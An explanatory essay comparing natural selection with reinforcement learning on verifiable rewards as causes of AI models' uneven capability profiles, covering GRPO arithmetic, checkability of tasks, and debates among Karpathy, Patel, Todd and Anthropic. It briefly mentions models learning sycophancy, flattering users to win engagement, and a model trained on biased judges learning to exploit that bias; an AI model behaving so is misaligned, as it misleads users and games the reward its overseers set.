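# Natural selection and reinforcement learning as sources of different intelligence profiles

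## Two optimisation processes and the idea of a capability profile

Natural selection shaped the minds of animals. Engineers shape today's leading AI models by training them to imitate human text and then rewarding them for solving tasks that a computer can check. Both are optimisation processes, meaning they change a system little by little in whatever direction raises some measure of success. The measure for an organism is how many offspring it leaves, while for a model it is how well it predicts text and, later, how many of its answers pass the check. Researchers compare the two processes because current models combine strengths and weaknesses in a way that no animal does, and the difference in origin is one possible reason.

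Two events in November 2026 illustrate the combination. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

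*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published four days after the announcement, covers tasks of the opposite kind. It contains 544 prompts that people find easy and that leading models still sometimes get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right at the first try. On a stricter score, which requires consistent success across repeated attempts and closely related prompts, the same five averaged 85.8%. People would also score lower on this stricter measure, so the drop alone is a poor measure of how far the models differ from people. The distribution of errors is more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning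 time helped far less there than on text and symbols.

A mathematician who could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis would rarely have trouble with the mugs. The models sometimes do, and whether their training explains this depends on what natural selection and reinforcement learning each reward and what each leaves unchanged.

### Natural selection and within-lifetime learning

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. Individuals in a population differ from one another, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Where all of this holds, the variants that leave more offspring become more common. In the simplest model, with asexual reproduction and a large population, the change in one generation is

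$$\Delta p = p\,\frac{w-\bar{w}}{\bar{w}}$$

where *p* is the share of the population that carries a variant, *w* is the average number of offspring its carriers leave, and *w̄* is the average for the whole population. Small advantages add up. A variant that leaves 1% more offspring than its only rival, and that starts out in one individual in a thousand, reaches half of the population in about 700 generations.

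Natural selection is an optimiser only in a loose sense. It favours traits that help organisms reproduce more than their neighbours in the current environment, regardless of whether those traits will be useful later. In small populations, chance can outweigh a modest advantage. An ability can disappear when its benefit to reproduction no longer outweighs the burden of maintaining it, as eyesight has in many cave fish. Intelligence likewise spreads only where its benefit to reproduction outweighs the burden of a larger brain.

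Learning within a lifetime is a separate process. A rat that learns its way through a maze changes the connections in its own brain, and its young do not inherit the route. Researchers dispute how much of an animal's competence comes from each process, but neither can account for all of it. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, gives the example of a newborn zebra, which runs and follows its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. A foal that started by twitching its muscles at random could not learn to run that soon, he argues, so the genome must supply most of the skill.

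In *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued to Karpathy that human DNA, at three gigabytes, has no room to specify every synapse in the brain. The genome actually holds less than one gigabyte, since it has three billion letters at two bits each, while the brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses. Patel concluded that evolution comes closer to finding an animal's learning algorithm than to storing its knowledge, and Karpathy largely agreed. On this view, an adult animal's abilities come from a long search over genomes and a short period of learning that the search set up. A comparison between natural selection and the training of models has to keep these two levels apart, because a single animal also learns by trial and error from reward during its lifetime.

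### Pretraining and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers build it in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. The network receives human text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates which small change to each weight would have made the actual next token more probable, and makes that change. According to Patel, Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

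Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, applied the same procedure on a small scale to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote out solved puzzles as sentences in a language of 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 symbols of a sentence describe the starting board, and each later symbol records which tile moves. A network that predicts the next symbol well therefore predicts the next move of a solution. The sentences don't include the rules, so the network can learn about them only by imitation. Pretraining on human text works the same way, with far more varied material.

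Pretraining produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text. Developers then train it on curated examples and on human judgements of its answers, which makes it usable as an assistant. In 2025 they added another major stage, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), according to Karpathy's review of that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). In RLVR the model attempts problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and an automatic check decides the reward. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the usual form in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*. The model receives a problem with a known answer, writes out some reasoning and gives its own answer. The reward is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. The reasoning itself is not rewarded. Even so, Karpathy observed, models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate steps and go back over their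 work without being shown how.

The method needs a check that is quick and reliable and uses few resources. For example, a set of tests can check a program in seconds. Writing a business strategy or a short story is hard to check because no comparable procedure exists.

### One step of GRPO

The most common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well an attempt at a given problem is likely to go, so they can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with each other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that removing the second network saves memory.

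Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at one problem and that two of them end in the correct answer. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO converts the reward *r* of each attempt *i* into a group-relative advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

Here *G* is the number of attempts, which is eight, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each correct attempt receives an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one receives (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

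The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make every token of the two correct attempts somewhat more probable in its context, and every token of the six wrong attempts somewhat less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. The procedure then repeats with new problems.

The size of the push depends on how rare success was. With eight attempts the formula gives these values:

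| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A single success in eight attempts at a hard problem thus carries seven times the weight of each success on a problem where seven attempts succeed. When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, a limitation that Shi and colleagues single out. They add that the signal is crude even when it exists, because all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. Training therefore reinforces a mistake in the middle of a successful attempt as much as the step that solved the problem.

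GRPO resembles natural selection in that only relative success counts. The formula for selection subtracts the population's average success from that of a variant, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from that of an attempt. But GRPO's group consists of several attempts by one model, and gradient descent calculates a separate correction for each weight. Natural selection involves no such calculation, and neither do evolution strategies, a family of training algorithms that try random changes to the weights. Another difference is that RLVR checks one answer to one problem, whereas reproduction depends on everything an organism does up to that point, from finding food to avoiding predators.

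### Capability profile and jaggedness

A system's capability profile is the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across many kinds of task. Jaggedness is how far that profile departs from the typical human pattern, with very strong abilities alongside very weak ones. Bhatia explains the popular phrase "jagged intelligence" as an uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do. Kelly and colleagues likewise describe a frontier that includes some very complex tasks but excludes some that look trivial.

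"Complex" and "trivial" in such descriptions mean complex and trivial for people. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, and almost everyone can recognise a friend's face from an odd angle, though the multiplication is far simpler by most technical measures. This unevenness doesn't count as jaggedness because human ability is the standard of comparison. An even profile is therefore one with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as a person's, whatever its overall level of skill. A system that did every task half as well as a typical person would have an even profile, and so would one that did every task twice as well.

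Humans have an even profile by definition when human ability is the yardstick, so their evenness cannot count as evidence that natural selection produces balanced minds. Natural selection also produced dogs, which are jagged by the same yardstick because they have a far better sense of smell than any person and can do almost no arithmetic. A fair test has to be narrower, for instance measuring whether success at one task goes along with success at others more reliably in animals than in models.

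### The debate of late 2025

The comparison is old, but it took its present form in the autumn of 2025. On 26 September Patel published *Richard Sutton*, an interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that language models start in the wrong place because they learn what a person did in a given situation, while animals learn from what happens after they act. On his account, a system that only imitates has no goal, and so no standard for judging one output better than another. Patel objected that imitation might provide a good starting point for later learning from reward, and that a model which had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning by computation, whereas knowledge of the physical world has to come from experience.

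Patel remarked that it was strange that AI models can solve mathematical problems beyond almost every animal but, unlike all mammals, do not keep learning throughout their lives. Sutton called this Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

Karpathy responded on 1 October with *Animals vs Ghosts*. He accepted that animals do not learn by copying labelled examples, but denied that they start from nothing, and described pretraining as a "crappy evolution" that gives a model its own head start. In a later post, *The space of minds*, he compared the pressures on animals with those on language models and attributed the models' jaggedness to the difference.

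There are three competing views. Karpathy holds that different objectives produce different kinds of mind, and that the difference may well be permanent. Others hold that general ability develops under either process with enough training. Todd (2026) argues along these lines in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that models are only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks and are catching up. The third view is that the objective matters less than what a system starts with and learns from. An animal has inherited structure and a body in the world, while a model has the text that people have written down.

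## The view that different objectives produce lastingly different minds

Karpathy stated this view most fully in *The space of minds*, a short essay from November 2025. He treats animal intelligence as a single point, or a small cluster, in a large space of possible intelligences. He argues that language models occupy a different part of that space because different pressures formed them. He and others have since added arguments about which tasks exert pressure on a model during training, and whether its abilities at other tasks ever catch up.

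### The pressures on animals and on language models

In Karpathy's account, an animal has to keep itself alive in a dangerous physical world, and natural selection has produced drives for status, dominance and reproduction, along with ready-made responses such as fear, anger and disgust. Animals are also social, so he thinks a huge amount of the brain's computation goes into reading others' intentions, forming alliances and telling friend from foe. He adds curiosity, play and an internal model of the world, which help an animal balance exploring against using what it already knows.

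Language models face different pressures. Most of their training signal comes from predicting human text, so they learn to imitate whatever part of that text a prompt resembles. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for completing tasks, which Karpathy thinks gives them an urge to guess what task they face and how to collect the reward. Companies also test versions of a model on many users and favour those that bring more people back each day. He blames this for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user, and calls the whole process "commercial evolution".

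From these lists he derives a prediction about capability profiles. Animals face many kinds of task at once, among rivals that adapt to them, "where failing at any task means death", so selection pushes them towards general competence. A model that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry" suffers nothing comparable, and training can leave the gap in place. (The strawberry error has a competing explanation, since a model receives the word as tokens and never sees the separate letters.)

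Karpathy acknowledges that brains and models also differ in their physical material, their learning algorithms and the way they run, since an animal keeps learning while a deployed model works from fixed weights. He ranks the objective above all of these "because it dictates asymptotics", meaning the state a system approaches in the long run. On this view, a better algorithm or more computation changes only how fast a system approaches that state, so two systems with different objectives would stay different however long they were trained.

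He concedes that models remain partly rooted in animal intelligence because they are trained on so much human writing. This complicates the argument about asymptotes, because a perfect predictor of human text would need to reproduce human abilities wherever writing reveals them, including abilities that no automatic check scores. For the difference to last, either writing must leave out much of what people can do, or reinforcement learning must pull models away from the human pattern.

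### An illustration with two skills

A small calculation shows when a difference in objective has lasting effects. The numbers are invented and describe no real animal or AI system. Suppose that an optimiser has four units of effort to divide between an easy skill and a hard one. It spends *x* units on the easy skill and *y* on the hard one, and the chances of success are

$$P_{\text{easy}}=1-e^{-x},\qquad P_{\text{hard}}=1-e^{-y/4},\qquad x+y=4$$

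The hard skill thus needs four times as much effort to reach the same level. The best way to divide the effort depends on what the optimiser maximises:

| What the optimiser maximises | Effort on easy skill | Effort on hard skill | Success at easy skill | Success at hard skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker of the two skills | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The product of the two | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
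| The sum of the two | 1.91 | 2.09 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| The easy skill only | 4.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |

The product is the chance of passing both tests, so it represents an animal that dies if it fails either. The sum represents a system that gets separate credit for each test. Switching from the product to the sum lowers the hard skill only from 0.46 to 0.41, while leaving the hard skill out of the score lowers it to zero. In this example, which skills the objective includes matters much more than how it combines their scores.

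With 40 units of effort instead of four, both skills exceed 0.999 under each of the three rules that score both, so the choice among those rules no longer matters. If only the easy skill counts, the hard skill stays at zero regardless of effort. The objective here therefore affects a skill's eventual level only when it ignores that skill completely.

Even that result assumes no transfer, meaning that practice at the easy skill does nothing for the hard one. If each unit of effort on the easy skill also counts as half a unit on the hard one, a learner scored only on the easy skill reaches 0.39 on the hard skill after four units of effort and 0.99 after 40. If each unit counts as a fifth of a unit, the figures are 0.18 and 0.86. Modest transfer therefore closes the gap eventually if it continues, so the case for lasting differences depends on transfer being very weak or stopping at some point.

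### Whether failing a task means death

Karpathy's premise about animals is too strong, because reproductive success comes in degrees. If a failure kills one animal in a hundred before it can breed, a variant that avoids the failure leaves about 1% more offspring, the same advantage that took about 700 generations to spread in the earlier example. If the failure kills only one animal in ten thousand, the same spread takes nearly 70,000 generations, and in a population of a thousand, chance would largely decide whether the variant spread at all. How strongly natural selection acts against a failure therefore depends on how common the failure is and how much it reduces reproduction.

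Animals accordingly survive with some glaring weaknesses. Reed warblers migrate between Europe and sub-Saharan Africa, yet a pair will feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size after it has pushed their eggs out of the nest. They lose that brood, but they can breed again, and cuckoos usually lay in only a minority of nests. Play, which Karpathy himself lists, also fits the premise badly. A cub that fumbles a mock hunt loses little because its mother still feeds it, and it can learn from the attempt.

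The premise is partly correct. An animal has to reach adulthood, find a mate and, in many species, raise its young, and complete failure at any of these stages reduces its reproductive success to zero. The stages therefore combine like the product in the illustration. Within a stage, abilities combine more like the sum, because one can often compensate for a weakness in another, as a good sense of smell can for poor eyesight. Since the product and the sum gave similar profiles, correcting the premise weakens the wider argument only slightly.

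A better basis for that argument is the breadth of natural selection. Anything that affects reproduction counts, even if no one could write a test for it. For example, an animal that trusts the wrong ally may leave fewer offspring. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), by contrast, a task that can't be checked automatically contributes no reward.

Natural selection also leaves many abilities unrewarded. Being able to prove theorems is unlikely to have helped anyone's ancestors have more children, so human mathematics presumably grew out of abilities that were useful for other reasons. If so, a skill can develop even when the objective does not reward it.

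### Which tasks a model can practise

Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, also from November 2025, set out which tasks the training of models can score. He starts from an earlier period of automation. Someone in the 1980s who wanted to predict which jobs computers would take over should have asked whether a programmer could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he argues, the most predictive question is whether a model can practise the work. The environment in which it practises has to meet three conditions:

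- It is resettable, so the model can start a new attempt.
- It is efficient, so the model can make many attempts.
- It is rewardable, so an automated process can score any attempt.

When a task is poorly suited to reinforcement learning, the ability has to come from generalisation ("fingers crossed", as Karpathy puts it) or from weaker methods such as imitation. He expects rapid progress, possibly beyond the best experts, in mathematics, programming and anything that resembles a puzzle with a correct answer. He expects slower progress in creative and strategic work, and in tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense.

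Wiblin (2026) reports a similar pattern in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, and many others have observed that "feedback density" seems to be the best single predictor of where AI will advance fastest. Feedback density is how much information a task provides about whether an attempt is succeeding or at least making progress, and programming provides a great deal of it.

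Some tasks are easy to score but hard to practise. In June 2026, Patel asked in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* why models had improved so slowly at operating ordinary software and websites. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop. But while a developer can train a model on programming by giving a thousand agents identical copies of an unfinished program, the developer cannot send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel calls tasks like the programming one "grindable", meaning that many attempts can run in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time.

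This adds detail to Karpathy's conditions more than it adds a new one, since a live website fails the tests of being resettable and efficient. The examples that the two writers give fall into different groups:

| Task | Resettable | Efficient | Rewardable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a program that has good tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buying an item on a live website | Only partly | No | Yes |
| Winning an election | No | No | Yes, after months |
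| Writing a good short story | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |

Some obstacles are likely to last longer than others. Developers can build copies of websites for agents to practise on, and Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can make these copies itself. But nobody can replay the months of events that lead to an election result, so a model cannot vary one decision a thousand times and see which version wins. A politician can learn something from losing one election, but models need far more examples in training than people do, about a million times as many by Patel's estimate. He argues that this is why the lack of replays matters so much.

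Patel does not conclude that the gap is permanent, and he proposes that models learn from their work after release. An agent might spend a week on a project and build up a long record of it. If the user approves of the result, the developer trains the original model to make the same predictions without the record that the agent made with it. This method, on-policy self-distillation, does not require an automatic check for each task. It would make the model's objective less dependent on what a computer can score, so Patel's argument is better evidence for a limit on RLVR than for a limit on artificial minds.

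### What laboratories choose to train

Karpathy revised his account in an April 2026 conversation with Sequoia Capital partner Stephanie Zhan. He still thought RLVR produced peaks in mathematics and programming. But many checkable tasks never enter training because they have little economic value, so he now attributed jaggedness to both whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it.

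He illustrated the gaps with the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. He reported that the best models of the time said to walk, although they could reorganise a program of 100,000 lines. He thought that developers had by then patched the strawberry error. Models therefore face a form of selection against their failures, but it depends on which failures developers notice and consider worth fixing.

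Karpathy's main example of the laboratories' influence was chess. Models improved greatly at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many people took this as a sign of general progress. Karpathy believed the models improved because someone at OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data to pretraining. Chess is easy to check, but if he was right, the improvement came from imitation, so the example supports the importance of training data at least as much as the importance of the reward.

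*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), which Karpathy had an AI model write from the transcript and then posted on his blog, condenses the revised account into a rough formula in which a spike in capability is the product of verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. These factors are not independent, since economic value matters mainly because it attracts training attention, which brings in more data. Nobody has measured the factors separately, so the formula is useful as a checklist but not for numerical predictions.

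Programming shows why the effects of checkability and investment are hard to separate. Wiblin says AI companies have worked on programming more than on any other skill because its feedback makes training effective, programmers' high salaries create a large market, and better programming helps automate AI research. Karpathy's original theory predicts rapid progress in programming, but one would also expect it if progress simply followed investment. A fair test would compare progress on checkable tasks that companies ignore with progress on hard-to-check tasks on which they spend heavily.

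Differences within programming are more useful, because the investment is roughly the same. In the conversation with Zhan, Karpathy complained that models wrote code that worked but was bloated, repetitive and brittle. He had tried to get a model to simplify microGPT, his minimal code for training a language model, but it could not. Tests can establish whether code runs, but elegance is much harder to score. This is one programmer's experience with the models of early 2026, but it is the kind of contrast needed to test the theory.

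Patel had earlier treated the laboratories' behaviour as evidence about how well models generalise. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he describes a conversation in which a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that training a model for that would be easy. Patel replied that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training procedure for every small part of their job. Companies were adding economically useful skills one at a time, and he inferred that they expected models to keep generalising poorly. The inference is plausible but weak, because a company that expected excellent generalisation in five years would still want a better product now.

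The revision makes the view more accurate but weakens its claim that the differences will last. If jaggedness depends partly on what companies choose to train, they can reduce it by choosing differently. Karpathy told Zhan that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, for example by having a panel of language models judge a piece of writing. He also saw nothing fundamental that would prevent models from acquiring better taste in code, and said the laboratories just hadn't done it yet.

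### General weakness and narrow strength

In another version of the view, the two main stages of training produce different levels of ability. Pretraining covers almost every subject that people write about, but it gives a model only a weak ability to work through unfamiliar problems. RLVR makes the model much better at problems like those in its training tasks, but on sufficiently different problems it falls back to the level that pretraining provided. Its capability profile is therefore uneven, with high ability only in areas where someone has built a set of training tasks.

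Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, meaning knowledge and practised skills, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* suggests that training language models builds the crystallised kind much more effectively than the fluid kind. Its author once expected that a model with human-level scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, would have general intelligence. Models now do very well on the SAT but remain mediocre at many other things. The essay grants that the evidence is unclear, since models show both general reasoning skills and uneven performance across tasks.

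People seem to have a higher general baseline than models. Someone can often reason sensibly about a subject they know little about, while a model, on this account, reasons well only about subjects in which training has given it a great deal of knowledge. More pretraining would raise the model's general baseline, and more training tasks would add areas of strength, but its abilities would remain uneven until developers found a more general form of reinforcement learning. Developers might have models design their own training tasks whenever the models met an unfamiliar subject. They might also reward a model for using reasoning to predict the next word of ordinary text, which would extend reinforcement learning to everything people have written but need far more computation per word than pretraining does.

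One objection is that some of what RLVR teaches applies to almost any task. Breaking a problem into parts and checking each part are useful habits in law or logistics as well as in mathematics. Small gains in reliability also have large effects on long tasks. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time. A general habit of checking could therefore improve performance on tasks very different from those used in training.

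It is also hard to predict from this account how far a model's abilities will extend beyond its training tasks. If a model succeeds at a task that nobody trained it on, a defender can reply that the task was similar enough to the training tasks, and if it fails, that the task was too different. Without an independent measure of similarity, either result fits the account.

### A lower plateau for hard-to-check skills

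Anthropic disputes the idea that some skills are falling behind for good. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) judges it unlikely that progress will stall, because every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, "has so far followed the same curve". Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026.

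Even if every measured skill has followed the same curve so far, hard-to-check skills could improve as models scale, perhaps quickly, and still level off below the point that checkable skills reach. Jaggedness would then be permanent under current methods.

Early data could not easily distinguish the two possibilities. For example, two skills could both start at a success rate of 2% and at first grow at nearly the same rate along ordinary S-shaped curves, even if one had a ceiling of 100% and the other a ceiling of 60%. When the first skill reached 13%, the second would be at 12%. Much later, the first would be at 98% and the second at 59%.

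A limit on transfer would produce such a ceiling. In the two-skill illustration, suppose practice at the easy skill can contribute at most two units of effort to the hard one. If the objective scores only the easy skill, the hard skill never rises above 0.39, however long training continues.

If the measurement is sound, Anthropic's figure rules out a plateau below 76% for the tasks measured. A Claude model counted a session as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. The tasks were also limited to programming. In one, Claude had to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The engineer gave it little guidance, but anyone could see whether the crashes stopped. Open-ended work of that kind is easier to check than a business strategy. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which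 goals to pursue, and accepts that more computation and data might never produce the judgement of a great researcher.

The lower-plateau hypothesis would gain support if a hard-to-check skill stopped improving well below human level while developers kept adding computation and checkable skills kept improving. It would be weakened if hard-to-check skills came to match those of the best people without targeted training.

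## The view that general ability develops under either process

On the opposing view, what a system becomes good at depends less on what its training rewards than on how strong the optimisation is and how many kinds of task it covers. Natural selection and reinforcement learning would then both produce general ability, though one might take longer to develop a given skill. Supporters accept that current models are much better at some tasks than others, but they expect the gaps to close.

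### The argument from shared structure

A system that has to multiply four-digit numbers could store the answer for each of the 81 million ordered pairs, or it could store the 100 products of single digits and a rule for carrying. The second option takes far less memory and also works for five-digit numbers, which the system may never have encountered. A learner that is rewarded for correct answers but cannot store 81 million of them has to find something like long multiplication, even though the reward does not specify that method.

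The general argument extends this reasoning from one kind of problem to many:

1. Many tasks share structure, so one procedure can help with several of them. Breaking a problem into parts is an example. (Empirical.)
2. The tasks in training are too numerous and varied for the system to store a separate solution to each. (Empirical.)
3. A system that reuses procedures can therefore score higher than one that stores separate solutions. (This follows from premises 1 and 2.)
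4. The optimiser is strong enough to find such procedures. (Empirical.)
5. Many of these procedures also work on tasks that training never rewards. (Empirical, and the most disputed.)

If all five hold, a strong optimiser produces abilities well beyond those it rewards, and two optimisers with different rewards produce many of the same abilities.

Premise 2 is open to doubt because a larger model trained on the same tasks is under less pressure to generalise, unless gradient descent favours compact solutions for some other reason. If a separate solution to a task takes up 10 units of a model's capacity, and a shared procedure takes up 60 units plus 2 for each task it serves, then a model with 100 units can learn 10 tasks separately or 20 by sharing. A model with 1,000 units that faces only 50 tasks has room for 50 separate solutions, so lack of space doesn't force it to share. Scaling supports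 the argument most clearly when the variety of training grows along with the model.

Natural selection fits the premise well, since the genome is far too small to specify every synapse. Human mathematics is probably a by-product of other abilities, and if so, it is some evidence for premise 5.

Patel gives two examples from AI in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Developers first built reasoning models to solve high-school mathematics and simple programming problems, and people now use them in many other fields. The transformer shows only that a learning algorithm can be general, since each new use required its own training. The reasoning models are better evidence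 for premise 5, although companies have also trained them directly on some of those other fields.

### Being worse and improving slowly

Todd wrote his December 2026 essay in reply to an argument he often hears against imminent superintelligence. The argument is that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer, so softer skills such as social judgement and strategic thinking will hold back its use in research and business. Todd answers that being worse at these skills doesn't mean models are improving at them slowly. He estimates that models are a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks, and the measures he cites include philosophical argument, legal work and creative writing.

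An invented example shows how easily the two can be confused. Suppose that the odds of success quadruple every year for both a checkable skill and a hard-to-check one, and that the hard-to-check skill is exactly two years behind:

| Year | Checkable skill | Hard-to-check skill | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% | 18 |
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 44 |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| 3 | 94% | 50% | 44 |
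| 4 | 98% | 80% | 18 |

The gap more than triples in the first two years and returns to its starting size by year 4, while the lag stays the same throughout. Someone who looked only at the first two years might conclude that the hard-to-check skill was falling behind for good.

The gap closes in this example because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, but many abilities have no such limit. If models keep improving at mathematics after they pass the best mathematicians, a skill that is two years behind can stay two years behind. Todd's argument therefore implies that models will pass human level at one skill after another, but not that their capability profile will become even. A model slightly better than the best negotiators and vastly better than the best mathematicians would still be jagged. Todd could be right that the gaps will soon stop limiting what AI can do, and Karpathy could also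 be right that its profile will stay unlike a person's.

Todd allows that creative writing, conceptual reasoning and research taste (the ability to choose promising problems and experiments) may be improving more slowly than average. He still expects four more years of current trends to produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks.

### Degrees of checkability

Todd attributes the lag to differences in how easily tasks can be checked. The usual training methods still work when checks are slow or unreliable, but they take longer. He adds that models generalise from tasks that are easier to check to those that are harder to check.

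If a judge picks the better of two short stories 90% of the time, a majority vote of three such judges is right 97% of the time. If each judge is right only 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 65 judges to be right 95% of the time. Training on the less reliable judgements is therefore many times more expensive, but a developer with enough money can do it.

The calculation assumes that the judges make independent mistakes. If they all prefer longer stories, adding more judges only makes the vote more consistently wrong, and a model trained on that vote learns to write long stories. Extra spending therefore overcomes random error but not a shared bias. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that "hard to verify" is not a single natural category. A comment on that essay predicts that AI will automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.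 Todd's argument is strongest for tasks that are expensive to check and weakest for those where nobody can say what a correct judgement would be.

Whether a task can be checked automatically also depends on how good the model is. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tests 12 models released over three years on the same task, reproducing a piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked uncheckable. More detailed scoring showed a steady trend that a verdict of useful or useless would have hidden. A task can therefore become trainable because models have improved at it by other means. This is evidence from only one task, and reproducing research has a known result to aim at, which many hard-to-check tasks lack.

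### Skills that improve together

Anthropic makes the most direct claim that different skills improve together, saying that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve. Many of its staff thought that Claude's code was worse than theirs in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though they did not all agree.

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be just another skill that models lack at first and later acquire. It says the same happened with explaining why a joke is funny, solving linguistic riddles and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe and want.

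To measure research judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers took a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

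The researcher had chosen poorly at these moments, so the scores are better evidence of improvement than of matching people. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Even if many skills improve together, shared structure may not be the reason. A company that trained a model separately on twenty skills would see all twenty improve, even with no transfer between them. Patel's earlier observation that companies were adding useful skills one at a time makes this a serious possibility. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to train a model on one skill and measure the effect on another.

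The words "can measure" also limit the claim. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, the research organisation Epoch AI argues that benchmarks have to run quickly and automatically, which restricts them to clean, closed-ended tasks. It gives the example of an OpenAI benchmark on which models soon matched industry experts while AI's economic effects remained muted. Benchmarks are therefore least likely to track progress on the skills most likely to lag.

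### Patel's change of mind

Patel published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* in June 2025, and until the autumn of 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November 2026 he said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

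AI progress in mathematics persuaded him most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar award.

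He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

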